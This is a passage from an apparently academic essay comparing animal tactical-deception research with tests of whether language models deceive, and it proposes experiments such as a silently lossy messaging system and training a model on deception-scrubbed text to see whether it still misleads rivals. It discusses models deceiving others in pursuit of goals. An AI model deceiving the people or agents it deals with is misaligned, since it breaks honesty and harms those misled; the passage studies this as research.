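The test of whether a deceiver takes account of what the other knows is less demanding for language models than for chimpanzees. One sentence told the model what Amy knew, but the subordinate chimpanzees had to infer what a dominant knew from whether her door had been open. The argument about behaviour rules also applies here. People in stories often admit things to someone who already knows and deny them to someone who doesn't, so a model could follow this pattern without representing Amy's beliefs. Ackerman's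 game is more like the chimpanzee experiments because the model has to infer what each player knows from who was in the room. But the standard false-belief story also has a person leave the room while someone moves an object.

The goggles test avoided this problem by making the animal rely on its own experience of something new. A similar test for language models could use an invented messaging system that silently loses certain messages. The model would discover the fault by using the system, then play against an opponent that relies on the same system. If the model took account of what the opponent had missed, its behavior would be less likely to come from a familiar story.

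The origin of a tactic is the hardest thing to establish. Shkolnikov argues that no existing experiment shows a model deceiving in pursuit of a goal of its own, since training or instructions could always have supplied the goal. This standard is very strict, because a chimpanzee's appetite for fruit comes from natural selection, yet a chimpanzee that tries to deceive a rival over fruit is still regarded as pursuing its own goal. For the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, the origin of the goal matters less than whether competition produced the skill.

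To test whether language models deceive because they imitate people, researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text with as much deception as possible removed, then have both compete for the same rewards. If the second model also began to mislead its rivals, imitation would be a much weaker explanation. Removing the deception would be difficult because so much human writing contains it, from detective stories to the rules of poker. But developers can at least choose what a model learns from, whereas nobody has recorded the years over which wild baboons learn their tricks.
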